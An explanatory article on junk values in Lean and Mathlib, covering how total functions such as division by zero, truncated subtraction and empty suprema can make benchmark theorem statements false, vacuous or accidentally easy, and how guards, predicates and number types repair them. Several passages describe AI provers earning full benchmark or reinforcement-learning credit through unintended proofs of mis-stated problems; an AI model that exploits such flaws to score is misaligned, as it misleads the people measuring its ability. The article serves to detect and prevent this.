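# Detecting and guarding against junk-value exploits in machine-checked theorem statements

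## How a checked proof can establish the wrong statement

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. Programs of this kind are called proof assistants, and others include Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle and Agda. Most Lean users build on Mathlib, a community library of definitions, theorems and proofs from many fields of mathematics. According to Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Lean constructs an explicit proof of each theorem and passes it to a small trusted program, the kernel, which accepts or rejects it.

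The kernel checks a proof against a formal statement, which is the Lean proposition that the proof has to establish. A person or a language model produces most formal statements by translating informal statements, which are theorems or problems in ordinary mathematical language. A formal statement is faithful if it has the same meaning as the informal one. The kernel cannot test this because the informal statement is not one of its inputs.

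The gap matters more now that developers train and score AI systems on whether the kernel accepts their proofs. A prover is a model or program that searches for Lean proofs. A benchmark gives the prover formal statements without proofs, and its score is the share for which it finds a proof that the kernel accepts. Two widely used benchmarks are miniF2F, with 488 Olympiad-level problems, and ProofNet, with 371 problems from undergraduate textbooks. Some developers also use reinforcement learning to reward a model for each accepted proof.

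*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026), an audit of five formal benchmarks, describes five steps from problem to score: someone chooses an informal problem, a person or model translates it into Lean, a prover proposes a proof, the kernel checks the proof, and an evaluation program counts the successes. The kernel's guarantee covers only the fourth step, not the translation or the counting. A training run that relies on this guarantee rewards an accidental proof as much as the intended one.

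Most kinds of translation error are ordinary copying mistakes, such as leaving out a hypothesis or half of a two-part question. A kind that is harder to see occurs when an author copies a textbook formula into Lean symbol for symbol but still changes its meaning, because some of the symbols stand for slightly different functions in Lean.

### Total functions and the case for them

In a textbook, a / b has no meaning when b = 0. Lean's division on the real numbers has the type ℝ → ℝ → ℝ, which means it must return a real number for any two reals, so Lean's designers had to pick a value for a / 0 and chose 0. A total function returns a value for every input of its type, including inputs where ordinary mathematics leaves it undefined. The conventional value it returns at those undefined inputs is called a junk value. Programmers often expect division by zero to cause an error instead. Inoue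 (2025), in *Lean does not panic when division by zero*, points out that a Haskell program stops with a runtime error when it divides by zero, whereas Lean's natural-number division returns a number.

Mathlib's designers could have required division to take a proof that the denominator is not zero as a third argument, giving it the type ℝ → (y : ℝ) → (y ≠ 0) → ℝ. Agda does this and tries to infer the proof where it can, according to a message by Dominic Mulligan that Mario (2015) quotes in *618*, a post to a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics. The pattern works in Lean too. In *Defining partial functions*, Huỳnh (2021) posted code for such a function and asked why nobody used it. Kevin Buzzard, who leads the effort to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, replied that he had once tried it himself.

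Functions that require such proofs are harder to use inside larger expressions. For example, 1 / ((2 / 3) + (4 / 5)) contains three divisions, so writing it requires proofs that 3, 5 and the sum are all nonzero. Rewriting is also harder. Suppose an expression contains x / z together with a proof h that z ≠ 0, and suppose z = w. If we replace z by w in the division, h is still a proof about z, so the expression no longer passes Lean's type checker. *Documenting lean pitfalls* (Voss, 2025), a discussion that collects traps for Lean users, includes a participant's example of a function that took a number and a proof that the number was below 3. Replacing the number 2 by a variable x failed with the error "motive is not type correct", even though x = 2 was a hypothesis. *A Formalization of the Generalized Quantum Stein's Lemma in Lean* (Meiburg, Lessa and Soldati, 2025) attributes the general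 preference for junk values to difficulties with such dependent rewrites.

When Srinivas (2023), in *junk values*, asked on the Lean community's forum why the library did not require proofs of validity, Oliver Nash answered that junk values let an author put off the duty of showing that the input was good, while a function with a proof argument collects that duty on the spot. He called the superiority of junk values an empirical observation, and left open that some new foundational idea might one day give the same freedom without them. Riccardo Brasca pointed to the theorems that users want to write. For natural numbers they want

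```lean
a ≤ b → b - a + a = b
```

with a ≤ b as an ordinary hypothesis in front, and they do not want the same fact wrapped in types that bundle each number with a proof. A condition such as a ≤ b here, or b ≠ 0 for a / b, is a guard: it keeps an argument where the function has its ordinary meaning. Under Mathlib's convention the guard moves out of the function and into the theorems about it.

Srinivas objected that if the proof of good input is in a separate theorem, nothing forces anyone to write that theorem. Johan Commelin replied that in Mathlib the obligation does exist in practice, because the library's theorems depend on other theorems, and those at the bottom tie a total function to its ordinary meaning. This holds for a library but not for a benchmark problem, which no later theorem uses. A missing guard that would surface in Mathlib as soon as somebody tried to use the lemma can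 stay in a benchmark until somebody reads the statement closely.

### The conventional values

Junk values are mostly 0, with exceptions that matter.

| Operation | Input without an ordinary meaning | Value in Lean |
|---|---|---|
| a / b in a field such as ℚ or ℝ | b = 0 | 0 |
| m / n in the natural numbers | n = 0 | 0 |
| m % n (remainder) in the natural numbers | n = 0 | m |
| m - n in the natural numbers | m < n | 0 |
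| Real.sqrt x | x < 0 | 0 |
| Real.log x | x = 0 | 0 |
| Real.log x | x < 0 | log(−x) |
| sSup S (supremum of a set of reals) | S empty, or without an upper bound | 0 |
| deriv f x | f has no derivative at x | 0 |
| ∫ f | f not integrable | 0 |

Division by 0 in a field gives 0 because of the convention 0⁻¹ = 0, which Mathlib's documentation uses for slopes and derivatives. LeanSearch's copies of that documentation, *Square root of a real number* and *The real numbers are an Archimedean floor ring*, give 0 for the square root of a negative number and for the supremum of an empty or unbounded set. *The Fréchet derivative* specifies the zero function wherever no derivative exists, and Lean community's *One-dimensional derivatives*, from an older version of Mathlib, has the same rule. Meiburg and colleagues give the value for integrals. Ammanamanchi and colleagues give the remainder by 0, m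 % 0 = m, which keeps the identity n · (m / n) + m % n = m true at n = 0.

Truncated subtraction on the natural numbers returns 0 whenever the true difference would be negative. In the 2023 discussion, Nash gave the example 12³ − (10³ + 9³) = 0, which Lean accepts by plain computation even though the true difference is 1728 − 1729 = −1.

Mathlib's *Real logarithm* sets log 0 = 0 and log(−x) = log x, so log(−2) equals log 2. Ammanamanchi and colleagues mistakenly list the value as 0 for every x ≤ 0. Mathlib's definition is meant to make log(xy) = log x + log y hold for all nonzero x and y, and to make the derivative of log equal 1/x everywhere except at 0. The difference between the two definitions can determine whether a statement is true. "Some negative x has log x = 1" is provable in Lean, with x = −e, but would be false if the logarithm returned 0 on all negative numbers. In the discussion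 that Voss opened, Alex Meiburg proposed an index of junk values for Mathlib and submitted a first file of them.

Suprema can hide the problem in another way, because the empty set that triggers the junk value need not appear in the written statement. In an example Floris van Doorn contributed to Voss's collection, the supremum of all real x with x < −3, written in Mathlib's indexed notation, is 0 rather than the −3 a mathematician expects. The notation unfolds into two nested suprema. The outer one ranges over every real x, and for each x the inner one ranges over the proofs that x < −3. For x = 37 there are no such proofs, so the inner supremum runs over an empty set and returns 0. The outer supremum is therefore 0, since 0 exceeds every number below −3.

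### Why junk values do no harm inside a proof

The equation 1 / 0 = 0 looks like the start of a contradiction. Multiply both sides by 0, cancel on the left, and the result is 1 = 0, from which anything follows. The argument breaks at the cancellation. Lean's theorem that (a / b) · b = a carries the guard b ≠ 0, and nobody can supply a proof of 0 ≠ 0. Lean's theorem that a natural number divided by itself is 1 likewise has the hypothesis 0 < n:

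```lean
theorem Nat.div_self {n : Nat} (H : 0 < n) : n / n = 1
```

Mathlib leaves the real numbers unchanged and defines one more function on them, which agrees with ordinary division wherever ordinary division is defined. A contributor to *Division and Mod by 0*, a discussion on the forum of the Rocq proof assistant, calls this function "extended division" and observes that a conventional proof, which checks that each denominator is nonzero, uses it only where the two functions agree. Wayne, in *divide by zero*, also stresses that the convention is consistent, but warns that a good choice for a theorem prover may be a poor one for a programming language.

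Consistency guarantees that the formal statement is true of Lean's functions. It remains to ask when that differs from truth about the ordinary ones, and here Meiburg and colleagues make the decisive observation: junk values can affect the meaning of a theorem only through its statement and the definitions that the statement uses. Their illustration is Fermat's Last Theorem, which the project under Buzzard's lead states in this form:

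```lean
theorem PNat.pow_add_pow_ne_pow
    (x y z : ℕ+) (n : ℕ) (hn : n > 2) :
    x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

The type ℕ+ contains the positive natural numbers. The statement uses addition, powers and inequality, none of which has a junk value here. A proof will use division, integrals and much else over many thousands of lines, and some step may well use 1 / 0 = 0. That equation is true for Lean's division, so the step is valid, and the conclusion about addition and powers still means exactly what a number theorist takes it to mean. Inside a proof, a junk value can at most make the proof harder to find, when a lemma the author wanted needs a guard.

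Definitions count as part of the statement, however far down they lie. Meiburg and colleagues met this problem in their own theorem. The quantum Stein's lemma concerns a test that has to tell a quantum state ρ from an alternative, and it expresses the rate at which errors die out through the relative entropy D(ρ‖σ), a measure of how well measurements can distinguish ρ from σ. The textbook definition has two cases:

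- D(ρ‖σ) = tr(ρ(log ρ − log σ)) if the support of ρ lies inside the support of σ;
- D(ρ‖σ) = ∞ otherwise.

The relative entropy D(ρ‖σ) is infinite when some measurement outcome can occur under ρ but never under σ, so that observing it once rules out σ. Mathlib's usual conventions would suggest assigning 0 in this case to keep the value an ordinary real number, but 0 is also the relative entropy of a state with itself. The lemma takes the minimum of D(ρ‖σ) over a set of states σ, so a single σ whose support misses part of ρ's would make that minimum 0. The kernel would still have accepted any valid proof of this altered lemma. The three researchers instead chose a number type that includes ∞, which made the algebra harder because ∞ − ∞ does not cancel. The choice also exposed an imprecision in the published proof, which subtracts two relative entropies as though both were finite.

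Auditing a theorem therefore takes much less reading than the size of its proof suggests. The library behind the quantum lemma held more than 1,000 theorems, 250 definitions and 15,000 lines of code in October 2025. To understand what the lemma means, a reader needs only its statement and the definitions it depends on, directly or indirectly, and can leave the proofs to the kernel. For a benchmark problem, this is usually a few lines, and any mismatch between the formal statement and the intended one will be in them.

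### One expression, three effects

In ordinary mathematics, the claim that there is a positive real x with (x² − 1)/(x − 1) = 0 is false. The quotient is undefined at x = 1. Everywhere else it simplifies to x + 1, which is greater than 1 for positive x.

A direct translation into Lean has a one-line proof:

```lean
theorem quotient_zero :
    ∃ x : ℝ, 0 < x ∧ (x ^ 2 - 1) / (x - 1) = 0 :=
  ⟨1, by norm_num, by norm_num⟩
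```

The proof takes x = 1 and then uses `norm_num`, a tactic (a command that builds a piece of a proof) for numerical calculation, to prove two goals. The first is 0 < 1. The second is (1² − 1)/(1 − 1) = 0, which reduces to 0 / 0 = 0 and holds because Lean returns 0 for any division by 0. This doesn't depend on the numerator being 0, since (x² + 1)/(x − 1) = 0 has the same "solution" even though its numerator is 2 there. The kernel correctly accepts the proof because the formal statement is true, but the formal statement differs from the informal one.

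Other claims about the same quotient come out differently.

| Claim | Ordinary mathematics | Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Every real x satisfies (x² − 1)/(x − 1) = x + 1 | True wherever the quotient has a meaning | False: at x = 1 the left side is 0 and the right side is 2 |
| Some positive x satisfies (x² − 1)/(x − 1) = 0 | False | True, by x = 1 |
| Every real x satisfies (x² − 1)/(x − 1) = x²/(x − 1) − 1/(x − 1) | True wherever the quotients have a meaning | True: at x = 1 both sides are 0 |

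A junk value can make a statement false, make it true or easier to prove for a reason its author never intended, or change nothing. Which of the first two happens often depends on the quantifier. A claim about every x is false if it fails at a single junk input, while a claim that some x exists is true if a junk input happens to satisfy it. If a benchmark contains a false statement, every prover will fail that problem, however capable it is. A prover that finds an unintended proof, however, gets full credit without solving the intended problem.

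An unintended proof can also come from the hypotheses. FormalMath, a benchmark of 5,560 problems, includes one about a sequence a₁, a₂, … in which, for every positive n, the terms a_d over all divisors d of n add up to 2ⁿ. Proving that n divides a_n takes nontrivial number theory. Ammanamanchi and colleagues point out that in the Lean version, n ranges over all natural numbers, including 0. Every positive integer divides 0, but Mathlib by convention gives 0 an empty set of divisors. For n = 0 the sum is therefore 0, while the hypothesis requires 2⁰ = 1. No sequence can satisfy this, so the statement is vacuous, meaning that its hypotheses contradict each other and any conclusion follows. A prover only has to set n = 0 in the hypothesis. The error is hard to notice because the formal theorem is true and its conclusion also holds in the original problem, even though the formal proof is far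 too easy.

Harmless cases are common, and Mathlib relies on them. The rule (a + b)/c = a/c + b/c doesn't need the hypothesis that c is nonzero, because both sides are 0 when c = 0. Mathlib's change-of-variables formula for integrals doesn't require the function to be integrable, because both sides are 0 when it is not. Group theorists who use Mathlib measure the size of a group with a function that returns 0 for infinite groups. In the discussion that Srinivas began, Thomas Browning called 0 the perfect junk value for this function, because most of the theorems concern multiplication and divisibility, and every number divides 0. Buzzard had argued that nobody should depend on the value a function returns outside its proper domain. He later conceded to Voss, who had noticed how many of Mathlib's lemmas do depend on it, that some junk values are better than others. An expression that can reach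 a junk value is therefore not proof of a defect, and a search for such expressions will also flag a good deal of sound mathematics.

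## Adding hypotheses that keep arguments inside the meaningful domain

The most direct defense is to add the missing hypotheses to the formal statement. The author lists every operation in it that can return a junk value and, for each one, adds the condition under which the operation has its ordinary meaning.

| Operation | Guard in Lean | Meaning of the guard |
|---|---|---|
| a / b, and m % n | b ≠ 0, and n ≠ 0 | the divisor is not zero |
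| m - n in the natural numbers | n ≤ m | the true difference is not negative |
| Real.sqrt x | 0 ≤ x | x is nonnegative |
| Real.log x | 0 < x | x is positive |
| sSup S | S.Nonempty and BddAbove S | S has an element and an upper bound |
| sInf S | S.Nonempty and BddBelow S | S has an element and a lower bound |
| deriv f x | DifferentiableAt ℝ f x | f has a derivative at x |
| ∫ x, f x ∂μ | Integrable f μ | the integral of f exists |
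| ∑' n, a n | Summable a | the infinite series converges |

For real a, b and c, the expression √(a − b) / log c needs three hypotheses: b ≤ a for the square root, 0 < c for the logarithm, and c ≠ 1 for the division, since log 1 = 0. The last is easy to miss because no zero is visible in the expression. If a and b are natural numbers and Lean subtracts them before taking the root, the hypothesis 0 ≤ a - b excludes nothing, because truncated subtraction never returns a value below 0. The hypothesis has to be b ≤ a, which involves no subtraction.

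Rewording a statement sometimes makes the guard unnecessary. In Voss's collection of pitfalls, Terence Tao recommends replacing "P(n) for every n ≥ 1" with "P(n + 1) for every n". Every n - 1 in the original then becomes n.

A junk value can also come from deep inside an operation's definition. The Riemann hypothesis says that every zero of the zeta function ζ(s), apart from those at the negative even integers, has real part 1/2. The function is defined at every complex number except s = 1. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) report in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* that Loeffler's first formal statement of the hypothesis omitted the guard s ≠ 1. Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg noticed the gap. If Lean's value for ζ(1) were 0, then s = 1 would be a zero with real part 1, and the formal statement would be false for a reason unrelated to Riemann's question.

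Lean's ζ(1) got its value by accident, from a term 1/(1 − s) in an intermediate step, which Lean evaluates to 0 at s = 1. After a long calculation, Loeffler and Stoll found that this value is (γ − log 4π)/2, or about −0.98, where γ ≈ 0.577 is the Euler–Mascheroni constant. The original statement was therefore correct, but only by luck. Mathlib's current version includes the hypothesis s ≠ 1 anyway, as Buzzard pointed out in *Division by zero; integrating non-integrable functions* (Boldt, 2025), a discussion on the Lean community's forum. Another participant, Etienne Marion, advised authors who are unsure to add whatever hypotheses they would expect on paper. Following that advice here would have made the long calculation unnecessary.

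Operations in the table can sometimes be left unguarded. *IMO Lean formalization conventions*, Myers's guide to stating problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), requires only that the complete expression have the right value. In n * (n - 1) / 2, the subtraction returns a junk value at n = 0, but multiplying by n gives the correct result of 0. The inequality a < b - c in the natural numbers also needs no guard. When c exceeds b, the true difference is negative and Lean's is 0, so the inequality is false either way. But a small change to the statement can make a guard necessary. With ≤ in place of <, the values a = 0, b = 2 and c = 3 give 0 ≤ 0 in Lean, which is true, but 0 ≤ −1 in ordinary arithmetic, which is false.

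### Where the guard goes

In *Opaque junk values for partial functions* (Voss, 2023), Eric Wieser gave a small example of a statement that goes wrong without a guard:

```lean
example : ∃ x : ℚ, 2 / x = 3 / x := ⟨0, by simp⟩
```

Lean accepts x = 0 as a solution of 2 / x = 3 / x because both sides are 0 there. To repair the statement, the author adds the condition x ≠ 0 with "and": ∃ x : ℚ, x ≠ 0 ∧ 2 / x = 3 / x. This version is false, as it should be. In a statement about every x, the guard has to be an implication, as in ∀ x : ℚ, x ≠ 0 → 2 / x ≠ 3 / x.

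Swapping the two forms creates a new error. Suppose an author wants to repair the claim that some positive x satisfies (x² − 1)/(x − 1) = 0, and writes the guard as an implication:

```lean
example : ∃ x : ℝ, x ≠ 1 → 0 < x ∧ (x ^ 2 - 1) / (x - 1) = 0 :=
  ⟨1, fun h => (h rfl).elim⟩
```

The proof again takes x = 1. The hypothesis 1 ≠ 1 is false, so the implication is true whatever follows the arrow, even 0 = 1. This makes the guarded claim worse than the unguarded one, which at least depended on a junk value. The opposite mistake, ∀ x, x ≠ 1 ∧ P x, makes the statement false, because it claims that every real number differs from 1.

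Wieser argued that a missing guard does no harm when the quantifier is an outermost "for every". Jireh Loreaux explained that if Q(x) holds for every x, it also holds for every x that satisfies a guard, but a witness for "some x satisfies Q(x)" may be an x that the guard would exclude. This reassures readers of a proved theorem, but it helps a benchmark author less, because a statement with no proof yet may be false at the junk input.

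The direction also reverses inside a hypothesis. Consider this theorem, whose hypothesis has no guard:

```lean
theorem f_two (f : ℝ → ℝ) (h : ∀ x, f x / x = 1) : f 2 = 2
```

At x = 0 the hypothesis becomes 0 = 1, so no function satisfies it and the statement is vacuous. A prover could derive f 2 = 5 just as easily. In the same 2023 discussion, Martin Dvořák asked why anyone would write a hypothesis of this type, such as ∀ x, 1 / x ≠ 0. People often do so when stating functional equations and recurrences. The FormalMath problem about divisor sums had the same defect because its hypothesis ranged over every n, including 0.

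| Claim that lacks its guard | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Conclusion: every x satisfies Q(x) | The claim fails at a junk input, so nobody can prove the theorem |
| Conclusion: some x satisfies Q(x) | A junk input is a witness, so the proof is accidental |
| Hypothesis: every x satisfies Q(x) | The prover gets a false or unintended fact about a junk input |
| Hypothesis: some x satisfies Q(x) | The theorem also has to hold when the only such x is a junk input |

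In Voss's 2023 discussion, Mario Carneiro proposed a uniform test of whether a statement would still type-check if division required a proof that the divisor is nonzero. The test rejects ∀ x, 2 / x ≠ 3 / x and accepts it once the hypothesis x ≠ 0 is added. Wieser objected that it also rejects harmless statements such as ∀ x, x / x * x = x, which is true in Lean even at 0. A more serious problem for benchmarks is that the test can accept faulty statements. The guard in ∃ x, x ≠ 1 → P x is misplaced, but it passes the test because x ≠ 1 is available to everything after the arrow. An author has to check separately that each guard under "there exists" is a conjunct.

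It also matters whether a guard is a hypothesis or part of the conclusion. Under the convention in Myers's guide, a division in a hypothesis of the informal problem implies that its divisor is nonzero, so the author adds this as a hypothesis. If the division first appears in the conclusion, the solver must prove that the divisor is nonzero. Likewise, if the conclusion mentions the circle through X, Y and Z, the solver must show that the three points form a nondegenerate triangle. If the author instead adds such a condition as a hypothesis, the prover can assume something that a human contestant would have had to prove.

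### Predicates that include the guard

For several operations, Mathlib has a predicate that combines the guard with the value. `HasDerivAt f c x` means that f has a derivative at x and that it equals c, while `deriv f x = c` doesn't require the derivative to exist. For example, the absolute value function has no derivative at 0, so `HasDerivAt (fun x : ℝ => |x|) 0 0` is false, but `deriv (fun x : ℝ => |x|) 0 = 0` is true because `deriv` returns the junk value 0 where there is no derivative.

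The difference disappears when c is a specific nonzero number. If f had no derivative at x, `deriv f x` would be 0, so `deriv f x = 5` can only hold when the derivative exists. The same reasoning applies to quotients, integrals, infinite sums and suprema of real sets, which all have the junk value 0. It doesn't apply to the logarithm, since log(−e) = 1 in Lean. It also fails when the right side is 0 or an unknown that the prover can choose.

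For infinite series, `HasSum a t` means that the series converges to t, whereas `∑' n, a n = t` also holds for a divergent series if t = 0. Loeffler and Stoll's function `LSeries`, which sums the terms f(n)/nˢ of an L-series, returns 0 where the series does not converge absolutely, so they added the predicates `LSeriesSummable` and `LSeriesHasSum` to state when it converges.

Even `HasSum` can be too strict, because Mathlib's default infinite sum requires real series to converge absolutely, meaning that the series of absolute values must also converge. The series 1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + … converges to π/4, but not absolutely, so its default sum in Lean is 0 and the `HasSum` version of the formula is false. Adding `Summable` as a hypothesis makes the statement vacuous, because the series doesn't satisfy it. Mathlib instead states the formula as a limit of partial sums.

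Minimum problems can be stated with `IsLeast S m`, which means that m belongs to S and that no element of S is smaller. The equation `sInf S = m` is weaker. For the real numbers, `sInf S = 0` holds if S is empty or has no lower bound, because 0 is the junk value. It also holds for the open interval from 0 to 1, where 0 is the true infimum but not an element of the set. *sInf S ∈ S* (Dvořák, 2024) asked for a proof that a nonempty set with a lower bound contains its infimum. Yaël Dillies replied that this needs an order with only finitely many elements between any two, which is true of the integers but not of the real numbers. For natural numbers, only the empty set causes trouble, but that case matters in a problem that asks for the smallest n with some property, because `sInf` gives 0 even if no n has the property. Myers recommends `IsLeast` and `IsGreatest` for such problems because the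 solver must then prove that the extreme value exists.

Mathlib has no single predicate for an equation between two integrals. Its change-of-variables formula holds without any assumption on the integrand, and Boldt worried that one side might be 0 because its integral does not exist while the other integral exists and equals 0. Sébastien Gouëzel answered that a neighboring theorem rules this out by showing that either integral exists exactly when the other does. A library can put the equation and the existence claim in separate theorems, but a benchmark problem has to include both if the informal problem means both.

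### The nested supremum

Guards can fail to help when the notation itself creates the junk input. In Floris van Doorn's example from the last section, the condition x < −3 looks like a guard on x, but Lean treats it as the range of a second supremum inside the first:

```lean
⨆ (x : ℝ) (_ : x < -3), x
```

The inner supremum is x where the condition holds and the junk value 0 everywhere else. These extra zeros raise the outer supremum from −3 to 0. With the bound 3 instead of −3, the same notation gives the correct answer, 3, because the zeros lie below it, so trying the notation on a positive example won't reveal the problem.

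The mirror-image problem affects infima more often, because most textbook examples involve positive numbers. Loeffler (2024) showed in *sup and inf over sets* that the nested infimum of x over {1} is 0, and Van Doorn added that it is also 0 over the interval from 2 to 3.

Two formulations give −3 in the original example:

```lean
⨆ x : {x : ℝ // x < -3}, (x : ℝ)
sSup {x : ℝ | x < -3}
```

In the version with braces after the colon, x ranges over a subtype, the type of real numbers that come with a proof of x < −3. Since x takes no other values, no inner supremum arises. The `sSup` version collects the numbers into a set and takes its supremum. Both versions still need the set to be nonempty and bounded above, as it is here. An author can include those conditions by writing `IsLUB {x : ℝ | x < -3} (-3)`, which means that −3 is the least upper bound of the set.

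Mathlib's contributors have known about the problem since at least 2024. The nested and subtype versions agree in number systems where every set has a genuine supremum and infimum, such as the nonnegative reals with ∞ added, because the supremum of the empty set there is the smallest element, which can't affect the outer supremum. Changing the notation has drawbacks, however, because many existing lemmas rely on the nested form. Wieser also pointed out in Loeffler's discussion that the nested form lets users swap or rewrite conditions where the subtype form makes ordinary rewriting fail. Johan Commelin preferred a correct but hard-to-use definition over a bad one that was easy to manipulate. Wieser replied that the same argument would require division to return an optional value. In May 2025 Kyle Miller was still working on a design that would treat the condition as a restriction on x.

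### What a guard costs

A redundant guard is usually harmless. In *Lower bound for set bounds sInf*, Tao (2023) posted a lemma stating that if every element of a set s of real numbers is at least a, then a ≤ sInf s. He included both guards from the table, that s is nonempty and that it has a lower bound. The lower-bound guard is redundant because a is already a lower bound, so it excludes no cases. The nonempty guard is necessary because without it, the lemma would give 1 ≤ 0 when s is empty and a = 1.

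A guard that excludes meaningful cases weakens the theorem. Requiring 0 < x for a square root excludes x = 0, where the root is well defined. Requiring f to be differentiable everywhere, when the problem only uses its derivative at one point, excludes many functions that the original problem covers. If the difficulty lies in the excluded cases, the formal problem is easier than the informal one.

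Applying the table mechanically can do more damage than that. In the natural numbers, (a - b) + (b - a) is a standard way to write the distance between a and b, because one of the two differences is always the true distance and the other is 0. An author who guards both subtractions adds b ≤ a and a ≤ b, which together force a = b and reduce the statement to the case of distance 0. If the guards are strict inequalities, they contradict each other and the statement is vacuous. After adding guards, an author can test whether the hypotheses are contradictory by trying to derive False from them.

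Library authors do the opposite and remove hypotheses that a lemma doesn't need. In an earlier version of Mathlib, *chore(*): remove numerous edge cases from lemmas* deleted hypotheses such as n ≠ 0, 0 < n or "this type is nonempty" from lemmas that were easy to prove without them. Its author found these hypotheses with a linter. The stated benefits were that the lemmas became easier to apply and some other proofs became shorter. The largest set of edits was in a file on unique factorization, where the author extended many results to trivial monoids, which have only one element.

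Leaving out the hypothesis makes sense for a lemma because many later proofs will use the lemma, and each has to supply every hypothesis. The lemma is also stronger without the hypothesis, since it still covers every case it did before, and its author already has a proof that it is true. The additional junk cases don't mislead anyone who applies the lemma only to ordinary inputs.

A benchmark problem has to match an informal original and often has no formal proof. Deleting a guard because the statement seems to hold without it risks making the statement false. Even if the statement remains true, the prover has to handle a case outside the original problem. Myers rules this out on the principle that a solver should not have to prove anything about junk values. Keeping such guards can conflict with Mathlib's linter. In *Suggested formalization conventions* (Myers, 2025), Jovan Gerbscheid reported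 that the linter flagged named but unused hypotheses in Myers's problem statements. Myers changed the notation where he could, but defended some unused hypotheses, arguing that if an Olympiad problem concerns a positive integer, its formal statement should include 0 < n even when the proof also works for n = 0. Gerbscheid suggested turning the linter off for those statements.

### Operations that demand a proof

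An author could avoid forgetting guards by using operations that require them. Mathlib has such a division, written `/ₚ`. Its divisor must be a unit, which is a number packaged with its inverse. For a nonzero x in a field, `Units.mk0 x hx` builds the unit from x and a proof hx that x ≠ 0. Wieser used this division to state his example about 2/x and 3/x in a form that can't be written without the guard.

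In *proper subtraction* (2023), Buzzard similarly asked how to extend a teaching game about the natural numbers so that x - y would type-check only if Lean could find a proof of y ≤ x. Henrik Böving suggested making the proof an argument whose default value calls `linarith`, a tactic for linear inequalities. Lean would then run the tactic at each subtraction, with access to the hypotheses there. Siddhartha Gadgil posted a working sketch that accepted 5 - 3 and rejected 5 - 6. It used the tactic `decide`, which evaluates concrete cases, so it would not accept a - b for variables even with b ≤ a as a hypothesis.

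These operations remain rare because they require so many proofs. Buzzard told Huỳnh that he had once defined a square root function that required a proof that its input was nonnegative. Proving √2 + √3 < √10 became painful, since new square roots appeared on every line and each needed its own proof. Computer scientists on the forum were amused that his function required the proof but never used it. In Boldt's discussion, Loreaux wrote the last section's nested fraction with `/ₚ` but still needed an explicit proof for the outer divisor, even after adding code that let Lean treat numerals such as 3 as units automatically.

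Reid Barton disagreed with the consensus in Voss's 2023 discussion. He argued that an author needs to know that each expression is well defined anyway, and that storing the proof inside the expression makes it available to automation later. Wieser gave an example in Barton's favor, a Mathlib operation that adds an element to a finite set and requires a proof that the element is new, so the rule for sums over the enlarged set needs no side condition. Wieser also noted a drawback, which is that many lemmas need two versions, one for each direction of rewriting.

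Voss had opened that discussion with the milder proposal of keeping total functions but hiding their junk values, so that nobody could prove equations such as 1 - 2 = 3 - 6. Gabriel Ebner replied that one hidden value shared by all operations would still make x / 0 equal to x % 0, and that separate hidden values would still satisfy general facts such as (a / b)² + 1 > 0. Returning an optional value can also lead to junk theorems. Mathlib's partial subtraction `psub` returns "no value" for 2 minus 3, but *Some Junk Theorems in Lean* includes a theorem that this result equals an extended natural number (a natural number or ∞).

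Most of these objections come from people writing long proofs. A benchmark statement contains only a few operations, so its author could supply a proof for each, and Lean would then reject any statement with a missing guard. Lean would still accept a guard misplaced under "there exists". The prover would also have to convert each of these operations back to the ordinary version before using most of Mathlib's lemmas, which adds work unrelated to the original problem.

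## Choosing number types and operations that avoid truncation

Some problems depend on exactly the inputs that a guard would exclude. Ammanamanchi and colleagues use one as an example in their instructions for language models that review benchmark statements. A quantity P equals t² − 12t + 180 on day t, for t from 1 to 6, and the problem asks on which day P is 160. The answer is day 2, since 4 − 24 + 180 = 160. With t as a natural number, the formal claim amounts to this:

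```lean
theorem day_160 (t : ℕ) (h₁ : 1 ≤ t) (h₂ : t ≤ 6) :
    t ^ 2 - 12 * t + 180 = 160 ↔ t = 2
```

Lean subtracts 12t from t² before it adds 180. For every t from 1 to 6, 12t is larger than t², so truncated subtraction returns 0 and the left side is 180 on all six days. At t = 2, the theorem reduces to 180 = 160 if and only if 2 = 2, which is false. The guard 12 * t ≤ t ^ 2 would make things worse, because it holds only for t = 0 and t ≥ 12. Since h₁ and h₂ exclude those values, the statement would be vacuous.

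Changing `t : ℕ` to `t : ℤ` repairs the theorem. Integer subtraction gives the ordinary value, and the hypothesis `1 ≤ t` restricts `t` to the original domain.

Truncation can also reverse a claim. A FormalMath problem from the same audit compares M, the numbers a² + 1, with N, the numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive integers. Since b² − 4b + 5 = (b − 2)² + 1, N is {1, 2, 5, 10, …} and strictly contains M, which is {2, 5, 10, …}. The Lean version uses natural numbers, so b = 1, 2, 3 and 4 all give 5, and N shrinks to {5, 10, 17, …}, which M strictly contains.

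In *Seeming contradiction*, a newcomer, Ozols (2024), had found that Lean proves a - N * ((a + b) / N) ≥ 0 for all natural numbers, which looked like −1 ≥ 0 when N = 1 and b = 1. Kevin Buzzard gave the usual advice that, since subtraction returns the same type of number it receives, authors should use integers if they want negative results, with a hypothesis such as a ≥ 0 where needed, and rationals if they also want ordinary division.

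| Expression | in ℕ | in ℤ | in ℚ | in ℝ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 - 3 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 / 2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 / 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An author who moves a problem from ℕ to ℤ can easily forget the hypothesis that restricts the variable to nonnegative values. For example, the least natural number whose square exceeds 20 is 5, but the set of integers whose square exceeds 20 has no least element, because it contains −5, −6 and so on. The ℤ version has to include the condition 0 ≤ n in the definition of the set.

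### How Lean selects a subtraction or division

The symbol `-` stands for a different function on each number type. Lean's *Auxiliary elaboration functions* describes how Lean selects one:

1. Lean arranges the arithmetic operators in the expression as a tree. Variables, numerals and applications of other functions are its leaves.
2. It determines the types of the leaves as far as it can, without yet giving unmarked numerals a default type.
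3. It looks for a maximal type, to which it can convert every leaf. ℕ converts to ℤ, ℤ to ℚ, and ℚ to ℝ. The type that the surrounding code expects also counts.
4. It inserts a conversion, called a cast or coercion, at each leaf that has a smaller type.

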